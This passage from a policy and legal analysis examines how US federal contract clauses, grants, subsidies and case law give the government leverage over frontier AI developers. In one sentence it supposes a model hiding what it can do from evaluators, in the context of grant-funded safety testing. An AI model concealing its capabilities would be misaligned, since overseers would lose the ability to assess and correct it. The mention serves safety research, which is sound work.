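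Nvidia proposed a general rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted this rule in the final clause, which defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

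This definition can leave out the firm that trained the model, even when the model is not open. Suppose an integrator uses a frontier developer's model in a cloud host's data centre, and the developer cannot see what officials type. The cloud host meets the definition because it handles government data. The developer handles none, so it apparently falls outside the clause, even though it decides what the model can do and which requests it refuses.

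Nvidia's rule suits a data-protection clause, since a firm that never holds the data cannot leak it. It works less well for safeguards, because the developer may have to tell the integrator about weaker safeguards only if their commercial agreement requires it. The Energy Department's clause avoids this gap because it applies at every tier.

### Notices, tests and suspension in the final clause

The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. GSA added this limit after the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) had criticised that draft for its scope and its departures from commercial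 practice.

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven-day period for reporting weaker guardrails and other changes for the worse begins when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose a developer loosens a filter on June 1, and the integrator that sells the model to an agency notices on June 20. The integrator has until June 27 to tell the agency, whose staff will by then have used the weaker version for almost four weeks. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

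The June draft required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable. The final clause gives agencies some warning when a contractor withdraws or replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another firm controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that firm's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

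These notice periods require little of a frontier developer. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told all its customers that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30, and recommended a successor. That was 61 days' notice, which suggests that GSA's terms may only put a common commercial practice into a contract.

The government has broader testing rights than an ordinary customer. Officials may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. They can test the product as the agency has configured it, including its filters, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. An agency with staff who could design the test could therefore check for itself whether a supplier's latest update had weakened a safeguard.

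The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time. This is less favorable to industry than the June draft, which had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". A suspension stops federal use of the model but does not affect the supplier's other customers.

If a contractor discovers that it has materially violated the clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. This requirement covers changes to a model, and it would also apply if a contractor found that a subcontractor had used an agency's documents to train a commercial product.

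The 2025 executive order directed agencies to charge a supplier for decommissioning costs if they ended its contract for breaking the unbiased AI terms. These costs could include removing the model and moving the agency's data elsewhere. GSA capped the supplier's liability for them after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value. The cap first appeared in June, along with a requirement that the government give written notice and time to fix a breach before terminating for cause.

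For AI agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of the intermediate steps, sources and human reviews that the system records. GSA acknowledges that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the agency, including the weights of fine-tuned models, and document the deletion.

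GSA also protected "government usage context", its term for records that exist because an agency used the model and that reveal something about the agency's non-public work. For example, a supplier might infer from a sudden rise in questions about one country's ports that an agency was planning something there, even if no single question revealed it. The definition closely resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

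Industry did not get everything it asked for. Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC had wanted a phased timetable, but GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after announcing it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements but told Will that some parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

### How few duties concern dangerous models

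Most duties in the final clause govern a firm's conduct under the contract. The contractor must protect the agency's data, report changes and violations, keep records and pass the terms to its subcontractors. A smaller group of terms protects the quality of what the agency receives. These include the duty to pursue accuracy, the overlap between old and new models, and the government's rights to test and suspend.

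Almost none of the terms govern what a firm does for customers other than the federal government. The foreign-control requirements come closest, because a company has the same owners whoever buys its products. But they exclude certain suppliers and do not require an American developer to behave differently. The accuracy duty may also affect other customers who get the same model.

The clause does not require a developer to notify GSA of a new model, even one that poses a serious danger, if the version that agencies use has not changed. For example, a developer could train a model that can break into company networks without human help and sell it to the public without notifying GSA, as long as agencies continued to use the previous version.

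Two months later, the developer offers agencies the new model as a replacement, and the clause becomes useful. Officials should get 30 days to compare the two versions, and their right to test the new model for safety is broad enough to cover its hacking ability. With help from CAISI, they might discover how dangerous the model is. They could then refuse to use it, but the public would already have had it for two months.

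The duty to report weaker guardrails is the other term that bears on dangerous abilities. If a developer serves agencies and the public with the same model, a notice about the government's copy could alert officials to a risk that affects everyone. But the duty applies only when guardrails weaken in a model that an agency already uses. It would not cover a model that had weak guardrails from the start or, apparently, an update that made a model much better at hacking but left its guardrails unchanged.

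None of the duties described here concerns how a developer protects the weights of its main models. The deletion duty covers only weights that a contractor fine-tuned for an agency. FedRAMP's security rules protect the government's cloud service and may protect the copy of the model that runs there, but the developer keeps other copies on its training and testing systems. Anyone who stole one of those copies would have the same model that the agency uses.

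GSA and OMB could have written broader terms. Biden's 2023 order had already told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their measures to protect weights and their red-teaming results. That requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, so it applied to developers whether or not they sold to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither M-25-22 nor M-26-04 put those reports into the terms of sale.

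## What federal contracts and grants are worth to frontier developers

A developer will accept a burdensome condition only if refusing would hurt it more. Losing only contract revenue would do it little harm. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four developers had ceilings of $200 million each. In November 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on OpenAI's agreement in one year, that would have been 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

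### Federal sales as a share of revenue

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The amount it has legally committed, called an obligation, can be far less. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by spring 2026. OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment came from a separate $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command staff. At its November rate, OpenAI earns the combined total of about $5.5 million in roughly an hour.

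Outsiders can't reliably total the federal money each developer receives. The Pentagon's other transaction agreements with developers do not appear on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending. When an agency gets a model through a cloud host or reseller, the records may show only the intermediary.

A fixed sum also matters less as a developer grows. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Doubling each figure to approximate annual revenue puts the $200 million ceiling at about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 0.6% in 2026. The ceiling was 0.05% of the roughly $400 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2025.

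The Pentagon agreement was only part of Anthropic's government business. In March 2026 the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to a court filing quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in total revenue. On those figures, public-sector customers would supply just under 3% of revenue, and a smaller share once sales outgrew that forecast. But Anthropic projected that its public-sector business would reach several billion dollars within five years, so a refusal could cost it more in future sales than in current ones.

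Later figures are consistent with a small federal share. According to Sacra, an investment research site, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. US accounting rules treat the federal government as a single customer for this purpose, so direct federal sales presumably made up no more than 10% of revenue.

Total federal AI spending is also small compared with the developers' sales. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year. A developer as large as OpenAI could have received all of it and still earned more than 90% of its revenue elsewhere.

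The count is rough, because a search for "AI" in contract descriptions includes projects in which AI plays a minor part and misses AI built into ordinary software. Even so, it shows that the Pentagon held 98.9% of the contracts' potential value, which is $91.8 billion if agencies use every option and place every possible order. All the civilian agencies together held about $1.1 billion. GSA and the Energy Department therefore have much less contract money to back their clauses than the Pentagon has to back "any lawful use".

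Federal obligations in the new batch of contracts were more than ten times those in the previous batch, although the new batch covers about ten more months. But Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in one year, so the federal share of a developer's sales can fall even while agencies buy much more.

Much of the money goes to large contractors that build systems around other firms' models. Palantir earned about 53.7% of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. The newsletter divergentcompute counted $1.04 billion in federal obligations to the company in the first half of fiscal year 2026. Palantir could hardly survive in its present form without the government, so it would have a strong reason to comply if an agency told it to replace one developer's model with another's, even if the developer being replaced could easily afford to lose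 the sale.

### Why developers sold to agencies for a dollar

In August and September 2025, the same four developers offered their products to agencies for almost nothing through GSA's OneGov deals. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for ChatGPT, and Anthropic charged $1 per user for Claude, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok.

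GSA claimed in September 2026 that its AI deals had saved $1.4 billion on tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. Many agencies would have bought less at the usual prices, so the vendors probably gave up less than $1.4 billion in revenue.

The most likely motive was to win customers who would pay later. A developer that eventually sold every federal employee a licence for $240 a year would earn $840 million annually, which is worth pursuing but under 2% of OpenAI's revenue in November 2026. Switching to another developer would also be expensive, because employees would have learned to use the product and their agencies would have built software around it.

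ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades for a limited time after a major hack, knowing that many would find it hard to leave once the free period ended. In a later investigation, ProPublica warned that the cheap AI deals could bring similar hidden costs (summarised in Political Bytes, 2026).

Competition probably pushed prices down too. After OpenAI offered ChatGPT for a dollar, a rival that charged its normal price risked letting hundreds of thousands of officials get used to ChatGPT. Developers may also have wanted political goodwill or experience running their models under federal security rules.

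Prices have since moved as the first explanation predicts. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced its dollar deal with discounted usage-based prices that run until the end of 2028. Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount on its price per token, the small unit of text by which developers measure use. Agencies do not have to buy a minimum amount, according to Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

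At $1 per user, Claude cost an agency with 10,000 employees $10,000. If each employee now used $20 worth of tokens a month at list price, the agency would pay $12 per person each month after the discount, or $1.44 million a year in total. The bill would also be hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The dollar deals show that developers wanted federal customers enough to give up money to get them, but not that they needed the revenue. An agency that pays a dollar can't threaten much of a developer's immediate income by cancelling, but it can threaten the chance to sell at a higher price later. That chance matters most to a developer that expects federal demand to grow.

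### What revenue leaves out

Federal business can also affect what a developer earns from other customers. Private buyers may see approval for classified work as evidence that a model is secure, and may worry if a developer is excluded from federal work. In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said it might suffer "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

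Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so investors cannot judge from these warnings how likely the losses are. Anthropic's sales are evidence against such losses. Quartz reported after the exclusion that Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in their security operations. Poulson noted that Anthropic's projected annual revenue had reached $19 billion by early March, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and inferred that the feud had not hurt it financially. But the Pentagon had announced the exclusion only days before, too recently for those figures to show much of its effect. The growth since then is better evidence, although nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

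Defence contractors are a larger concern. In announcing the exclusion, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said that barring Anthropic from these customers would be "a death blow".

Anthropic could lose far more revenue from a large customer leaving than from losing the Pentagon agreement. Its five largest accounts supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If one of them, worth 5% of sales, left to protect its own military contracts, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion a year at its sales pace in the first half of 2026. That is eight times the Pentagon agreement's ceiling. Anthropic's executives told the courts that the total damage could run to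 billions of dollars. The Pentagon may therefore have leverage even over a developer that doesn't need its money, if the department can lawfully make the developer's other customers leave.

Classified work benefits a developer beyond the revenue it brings. The developer learns how its models perform on problems that no private customer can show it, and it gains authorisations and security-cleared staff that take competitors time to obtain. It may also have a sense of mission, as when Amodei presented Anthropic's defence work as part of protecting democracies. These benefits are hard to price, but they help explain why Anthropic bid for such work when its commercial sales were growing fast.

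Developers also need government permits for data centres and power plants, and permission to export advanced models. When the June export directive led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, the company was earning about $90 million a day. If the two models brought in half of that, five days offline would cost the company more than the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions.

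An observer told Fortune (2026) that the episode might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions. Anthropic evidently expects such pressure to continue, since it warned in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

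Selling to federal agencies does not reliably earn a developer the government's goodwill. Anthropic was among the most active suppliers of AI for national security, but the administration still excluded it from defence work and restricted its exports.

The parent company's federal business matters too. SpaceX sells rocket launches to NASA and the Pentagon, and Google sells cloud services to agencies. SpaceX stressed in its share prospectus that it needs strong relationships with government, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). If SpaceX's AI business refused a federal condition, the company would have to consider whether officials might retaliate against its launch business, where it has far more federal revenue to lose.

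### Agencies depend on developers too

An agency also loses if it drives away a supplier, which limits how hard it can press a developer. The government cannot easily build a replacement, because nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry. Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI that year, according to research that GAO cites.

Military and intelligence agencies relied on Claude before the dispute. They used it for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation (Amodei). Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to supply the national laboratories (Amodei). Poulson reports that Claude supported the Maven targeting system during the US attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion.

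Amodei then offered to keep supplying the Pentagon "at nominal cost", with continuing help from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose the tools during combat (Anthropic). Both sides had reason to avoid a sudden break, but the Pentagon needed the model more than Anthropic needed the payment.

Civilian agencies kept buying Claude. GSA agreed to the 40% discount on October 27, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic still stood, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave the company a sole-source (noncompetitive) award. A developer that loses one agency's business can thus keep selling to others, so it loses less by refusing the Pentagon, unless the president or the courts extend an exclusion to the whole government.

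Barring an AI developer from federal work can also hurt software companies that use its models. Figma, which makes design software, built the AI features in its federal products on Claude. The company told investors in May that it might struggle to sell to the government if agencies barred Anthropic and Figma could not find a suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). An agency that has never signed a contract with Anthropic may therefore still depend on it through software vendors.

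Agencies can reduce this dependence by keeping several suppliers, as the Pentagon did with its May agreements. GSA's new deal with Anthropic also leaves agencies free to stop buying at any time. An agency that leaves still has to test another model, rewrite software that relied on the old one and retrain staff. Its threat to leave is more believable if it has done this work in advance.

### Research grants and shared computing

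Federal research money gives the government much more influence over universities than over frontier developers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic science, has supported a network of AI research institutes since 2020, usually with about $20 million each over five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million, which exceeds the combined five-year funding of five typical institutes.

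NSF's annual budget for all fields is about $9 billion, little more than half of what Anthropic earned in the first six months of 2026. Frontier developers pay for training with money from sales and investors, so they have little reason to apply for grants with conditions attached.

Universities depend on federal funding, which covered 55% of the roughly $109 billion they spent on research in fiscal year 2023. In exchange, researchers generally have to share data, make their papers free to read and disclose foreign support. Some rules address particular dangers. For example, a 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

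Two universities' disputes with the administration show how dependence on federal money gives the government leverage. Columbia agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million and change some of its policies, and the government restored most of the $400 million in grants it had cancelled. Harvard refused a broader set of demands in April 2025, and officials froze about $2.2 billion in funding. Federal research money had made up about 11% of its operating revenue the year before. Harvard could keep refusing and sue partly because it has the largest endowment of any university, but the freeze still disrupted laboratories across the university.

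Grant conditions bind the researchers who receive the money, not the companies whose products they study. If a university team spends part of its grant on access to ChatGPT, OpenAI is an ordinary seller and does not have to publish its own research or let the team inspect the model.

Some NSF money pays for training large models. In August 2025 the agency committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and Nvidia contributed $77 million. The project is building language models for scientists and will publish them with their training data and code. A commercial developer would probably not accept that requirement for its best model, since competitors could copy the work. The grant therefore supports an alternative to the frontier developers without changing how they train.

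Grants can still affect frontier developers indirectly, by funding safety research. In 2023 NSF and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy awarded $10.9 million for such research. If a grant of this kind paid a university team to devise a better test for whether a model is hiding what it can do, NSF could require the team to publish the test. A developer might adopt the test because it worked well, but would be free to ignore it, or to run it and keep the results secret.

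University researchers often lack the computing power to study large models. In January 2024, NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, to give researchers access to computers, data and models. Applicants must explain their project and use the resources for it. Much of the support comes from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of technology, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and related subjects.

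Federal programmes usually pay developers, but in the pilot developers contribute to the programme instead. NSF can decide which researchers receive the credits, but a developer that disliked the terms could stop donating, and the researchers would lose more than the developer would.

### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ experts on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, and hold scientific and classified data that no company has. Partnerships with the laboratories give frontier developers access to knowledge they cannot buy elsewhere, which is worth more to them than any payment.

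In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI gained demanding expert users by providing a model the scientists could use in secure settings.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had been correct 96% of the time in early tests and that the company had begun using it on Claude's traffic, so the work affected ordinary customers too. The government contributed to a safeguard on a frontier model without buying the safeguard or making it a condition of a sale. Anthropic could not easily have built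 it alone, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

President Trump expanded the laboratories' role in November 2025 with an order creating the Genesis Mission. The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and use them to train specialised models and AI agents for research. The department announced more than $320 million in related investments the next month, mainly for projects led by the laboratories and their research partners. It also signed agreements to collaborate with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

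Those agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out plans to work together and usually don't bind either side to spend money. Access to the platform comes with firmer conditions. Trump's order requires security standards and vetting for outside partners that use it, and rules on who owns the resulting inventions. A developer that wanted its model to learn from the laboratories' data would have to accept these rules for the shared work, but not for the models it trains in its own data centres.

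The department's machines could support much more training than a university's could. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips at its Colossus site in Memphis. A frontier developer might value time on Solstice for a scientific project, especially one that used restricted data, but not need it to train its next general model.

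### Chip subsidies and federal land

The largest subsidies go to chipmakers, further up the supply chain. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing, and its biggest awards went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. A separate tax credit covers part of the cost of new factories. Frontier developers benefit if these subsidies lead to more or cheaper chips, but they do not receive the awards or make the attached commitments.

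Besides the limits on expansion in China, recipients accepted restrictions on using the money for share buybacks, and those with the largest awards had to plan childcare for their workers. None of these terms governs how customers may use the finished chips. The government could in principle have required subsidised manufacturers to build security features into their chips, which would have affected every developer that used them. But that condition would apply to the product, and developers would have no part in negotiating it.

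A subsidy can give the government strong leverage over a company that needs cash, as it did with Intel. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and its original award of nearly $7.9 billion equalled about 15% of its revenue that year. In August 2025 Intel gave the government a stake of about 10% in return for grants it had already won but mostly not yet received. No federal award gives the government comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

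Federal land was more directly tied to frontier training than any of the grants. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer sites for very large AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to pay for the construction and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed on the site. The evaluation requirement would have applied whether or not any agency wanted to buy the model.

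Trump revoked the order that July, before any data centre had opened under it. His replacement offered faster permits and access to federal land without the requirement to evaluate models. The Energy Department chose four sites, including land at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Even under Biden's order, a developer could have avoided that requirement by building on private land, where most of the industry's data centres already stood.

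## How far the law lets the government attach conditions to a contract

A developer that wants federal business can still challenge the terms in court. The government may choose what it buys and can usually demand whatever makes the product fit its needs. Its legal position is weaker when it uses a contract to control what the seller does outside that contract. The courts worked out most of this law in disputes over strikes, wages, vaccines and diversity programmes.

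### Choosing a product and regulating a firm

Wisconsin once imposed a three-year ban on state purchases from any firm that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the state's argument that it was merely choosing its suppliers. Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter labour violations, a job Congress had given to the National Labor Relations Board. The violations also had no bearing on how well Gould would perform its contracts with the state.

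The Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency, under court order to clean up the harbour, required every contractor on the project to accept an agreement with the construction unions that banned strikes for ten years. Non-union contractors sued. The justices unanimously sided with the agency because a private owner with a deadline might want the same guarantee and the agency demanded it only for this project. The agency's policy would have looked much more like Wisconsin's if it had also refused to hire firms that used non-union labour on private jobs.

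However, a developer could not defeat a federal AI condition just by citing *Gould*. Wisconsin lost because federal labour law overrides state labour regulation, and no federal statute governs AI training the way the National Labor Relations Act governs strikes and unions. The developer would have to show that the condition violated the Constitution, or that the president or the agency lacked the power to impose it.

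### The president's power under the 1949 Act

Presidents who set terms for contractors across the government usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act's stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for purchasing, among other things. It also lets the president prescribe policies he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act. Government lawyers read the two provisions together to mean that the president may impose any term reasonably connected to economy and efficiency.

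*Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (Murphy 2022) examined 35 executive orders that presidents issued under the Act between 1993 and March 2022. Contract terms can have little to do with the goods the government is buying. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of a clause that encourages contractors to ban texting while driving.

The leading case for a broad reading is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had published voluntary limits on wage and price increases to slow inflation, and he required firms with contracts above $5 million to certify that they were complying. Unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economical purchasing. The court reasoned that lower prices would save the government money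 on its own contracts and that slower inflation would save it more later. The majority cautioned that its ruling did not give the president unlimited power.

Another statute barred the administration from imposing mandatory wage and price controls, but the majority reasoned that Carter's limits were not mandatory because nobody has a right to a government contract. A president could use the same argument to require federal suppliers to join the testing scheme in the June 2026 AI order, even though that order disclaims mandatory licensing.

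The same court set a limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). An order by President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers, on the theory that experienced workers make a supplier more reliable. But the National Labor Relations Act lets employers hire permanent replacements. The judges applied *Gould* to the federal government and struck down the order as regulation. They noted that federal contractors employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the labour force, so the order would have changed labour relations across the economy.

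*Reich* did not make the economy and efficiency test itself stricter. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices telling workers about their rights over union dues. The judges conceded that the link to efficiency might seem weak, but accepted it.

### Vaccines and the minimum wage

Courts became more sceptical of contract conditions after September 2021, when President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss less work, but federal appeals courts for the Sixth, Eleventh and Fifth Circuits ruled for the challengers between January 2022 and January 2023.

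The courts gave different reasons. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress's statement of purpose gives the president no power by itself, so he must identify another provision of the Act that he is carrying out. The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Its judges worried that a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight under the government's theory, since obesity also causes absences.

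The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, it was the only appeals court to do so, and it used the permissive nexus test. Biden withdrew the mandate that May, and the court later vacated its ruling as moot.

The dispute over the minimum wage was closer. In April 2021 Biden ordered contractors to pay at least $15 an hour. The Labor Department estimated that this would cost them $1.7 billion a year. It expected higher productivity and lower turnover to offset some of the cost, but did not estimate the savings.

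A Colorado rafting company that operates on federal land challenged the $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, and the Tenth Circuit (2024) upheld the rule. The majority held that better work was reason enough for the rule, even if it raised the government's costs, according to OutThere Colorado. It also found that Congress had deliberately written the 1949 Act broadly, according to SHRM's *10th Circuit Rejects Challenge to $15 Minimum Wage*. The company argued to the Supreme Court that the ruling gave the president a freestanding power to regulate any business the government deals with, as quoted in Atkinson (2025), *Justices Cement Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now*. The justices declined to hear the case in January 2025.

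By then the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024). It adopted the Sixth Circuit's reading of the Act and found no provision that authorised a minimum wage. The majority also faulted the Labor Department for not considering alternatives to $15. But it refused to apply the major questions doctrine, because it did not regard the wage rule as a "transformative" expansion of the president's authority. One judge dissented on the scope of the Act.

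The Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order in February 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Cir. Backs Biden $15 Contractor Wage, Adding to Split* (2025) reported. President Trump revoked the order on March 14, and the court then vacated its opinion as moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot* (2025). The revocation ended the dispute before the Supreme Court had chosen between the two readings.

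An essay in The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) defends the broad reading, noting that courts accepted it for decades and that administrations of both parties used it, for example to ban discrimination and require paid sick leave. The narrow reading gives more weight to the words Congress enacted, but it could put many of those older contract terms in legal doubt.

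A legally doubtful condition can also last for years if nobody sues. President Obama set a $10.10 minimum wage for federal contractors in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit noted that no one challenged the rule implementing it. States brought several of the later cases because their universities and agencies held federal contracts. A condition on AI training would directly affect few firms, and those that want federal sales might prefer negotiating to suing.

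### Retaliation and speech outside the contract

Even a condition that the 1949 Act allows can violate the First Amendment. The government may refuse to buy from a firm for many reasons, but it generally can't make the firm give up a constitutional right in order to get or keep a contract. Lawyers call such a demand an unconstitutional condition.

The Supreme Court applied this idea to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who then voted to end his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects a contractor from losing existing business in retaliation for speech on public matters. The contractor must show that the speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests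 as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

So an agency could drop a developer because its model fails too often, but not because its chief executive testified against the administration's AI policy. Anthropic has accused the Pentagon of retaliation, and four trade associations supported that claim in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The Court in *Umbehr* left open whether a firm bidding for its first government contract gets the same protection.

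In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that most groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Congress had also barred the groups from using the money to promote prostitution. They accepted that restriction but challenged the required policy, which some feared would drive away the people they were trying to help. The Court held that Congress may decide what its programme pays for, but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

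For AI, this distinction favours terms that concern the government's own copy of a model. OMB's neutrality terms in M-26-04, for instance, cover only models that agencies buy. An agency that required a developer to give its public chatbot the same political slant would be much more open to legal challenge.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the design of a model. TechNet and its allies say the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic alter Claude, which they call an "expressive product." A court might agree that choosing what a chatbot will say about politics is expressive, but treat testing whether it can break into a network as a matter of ordinary product safety.

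### The diversity clause as a current test

The Trump administration's diversity terms have tested these rules on current contractors. Trump's January 2025 order required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law. In April 2025 a federal court in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against its contractors and grantees, according to the law firm Ogletree. The judge thought the certification probably violated the First Amendment because it covered speech and programmes outside the federal grant.

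Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland also blocked the certification, but the Fourth Circuit lifted his injunction on February 6, 2026. Law and the Workplace's *Fourth Circuit Allows DEI-Related Executive Orders to Proceed* (2026) explains that the challengers had brought a facial challenge, which must meet a demanding standard. Schwabe's *DEI Clause Challenge* reports that the judges reasoned that the certification covered only conduct that was already illegal. Mondaq's *Executive Orders Targeting Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Stand After Appeals Court Vacates* notes that individual contractors can still sue if officials apply it unlawfully to them.

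Seven weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which explicitly relies on the 1949 Act. In the order, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026), he argues that diversity programmes shrink the pool of available workers and increase turnover, and that contractors pass the cost on to the government. Biden used the same kind of reasoning for vaccines and wages.

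Contractors agree to the new term as a clause in the contract, though people often call it a certification too. They promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which the order defines as treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting, training and similar programmes. They must give the agency access to their books and report suspected violations by subcontractors. If a firm breaks the promise, an agency can end its contract and bar it from future ones.

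The clause begins "In connection with the performance of work under this contract", but university faculty and minority contractors feared that it would reach beyond that work. In their April 2026 complaint, they described a construction firm that advertises in a newspaper for Black readers to find workers for a local government project. Its owner worried that the firm could lose federal work because of the advertisements. The plaintiffs called the clause an unconstitutional condition and cited *Alliance for Open Society*.

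Abelson refused to block the order on October 14, 2026. *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that he held the order prohibits only intentional racial discrimination, which federal law already forbids. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the ruling also confirmed that the clause covers only a firm's work on the contract that contains it. If so, the challengers still got much of the narrow reading they wanted.

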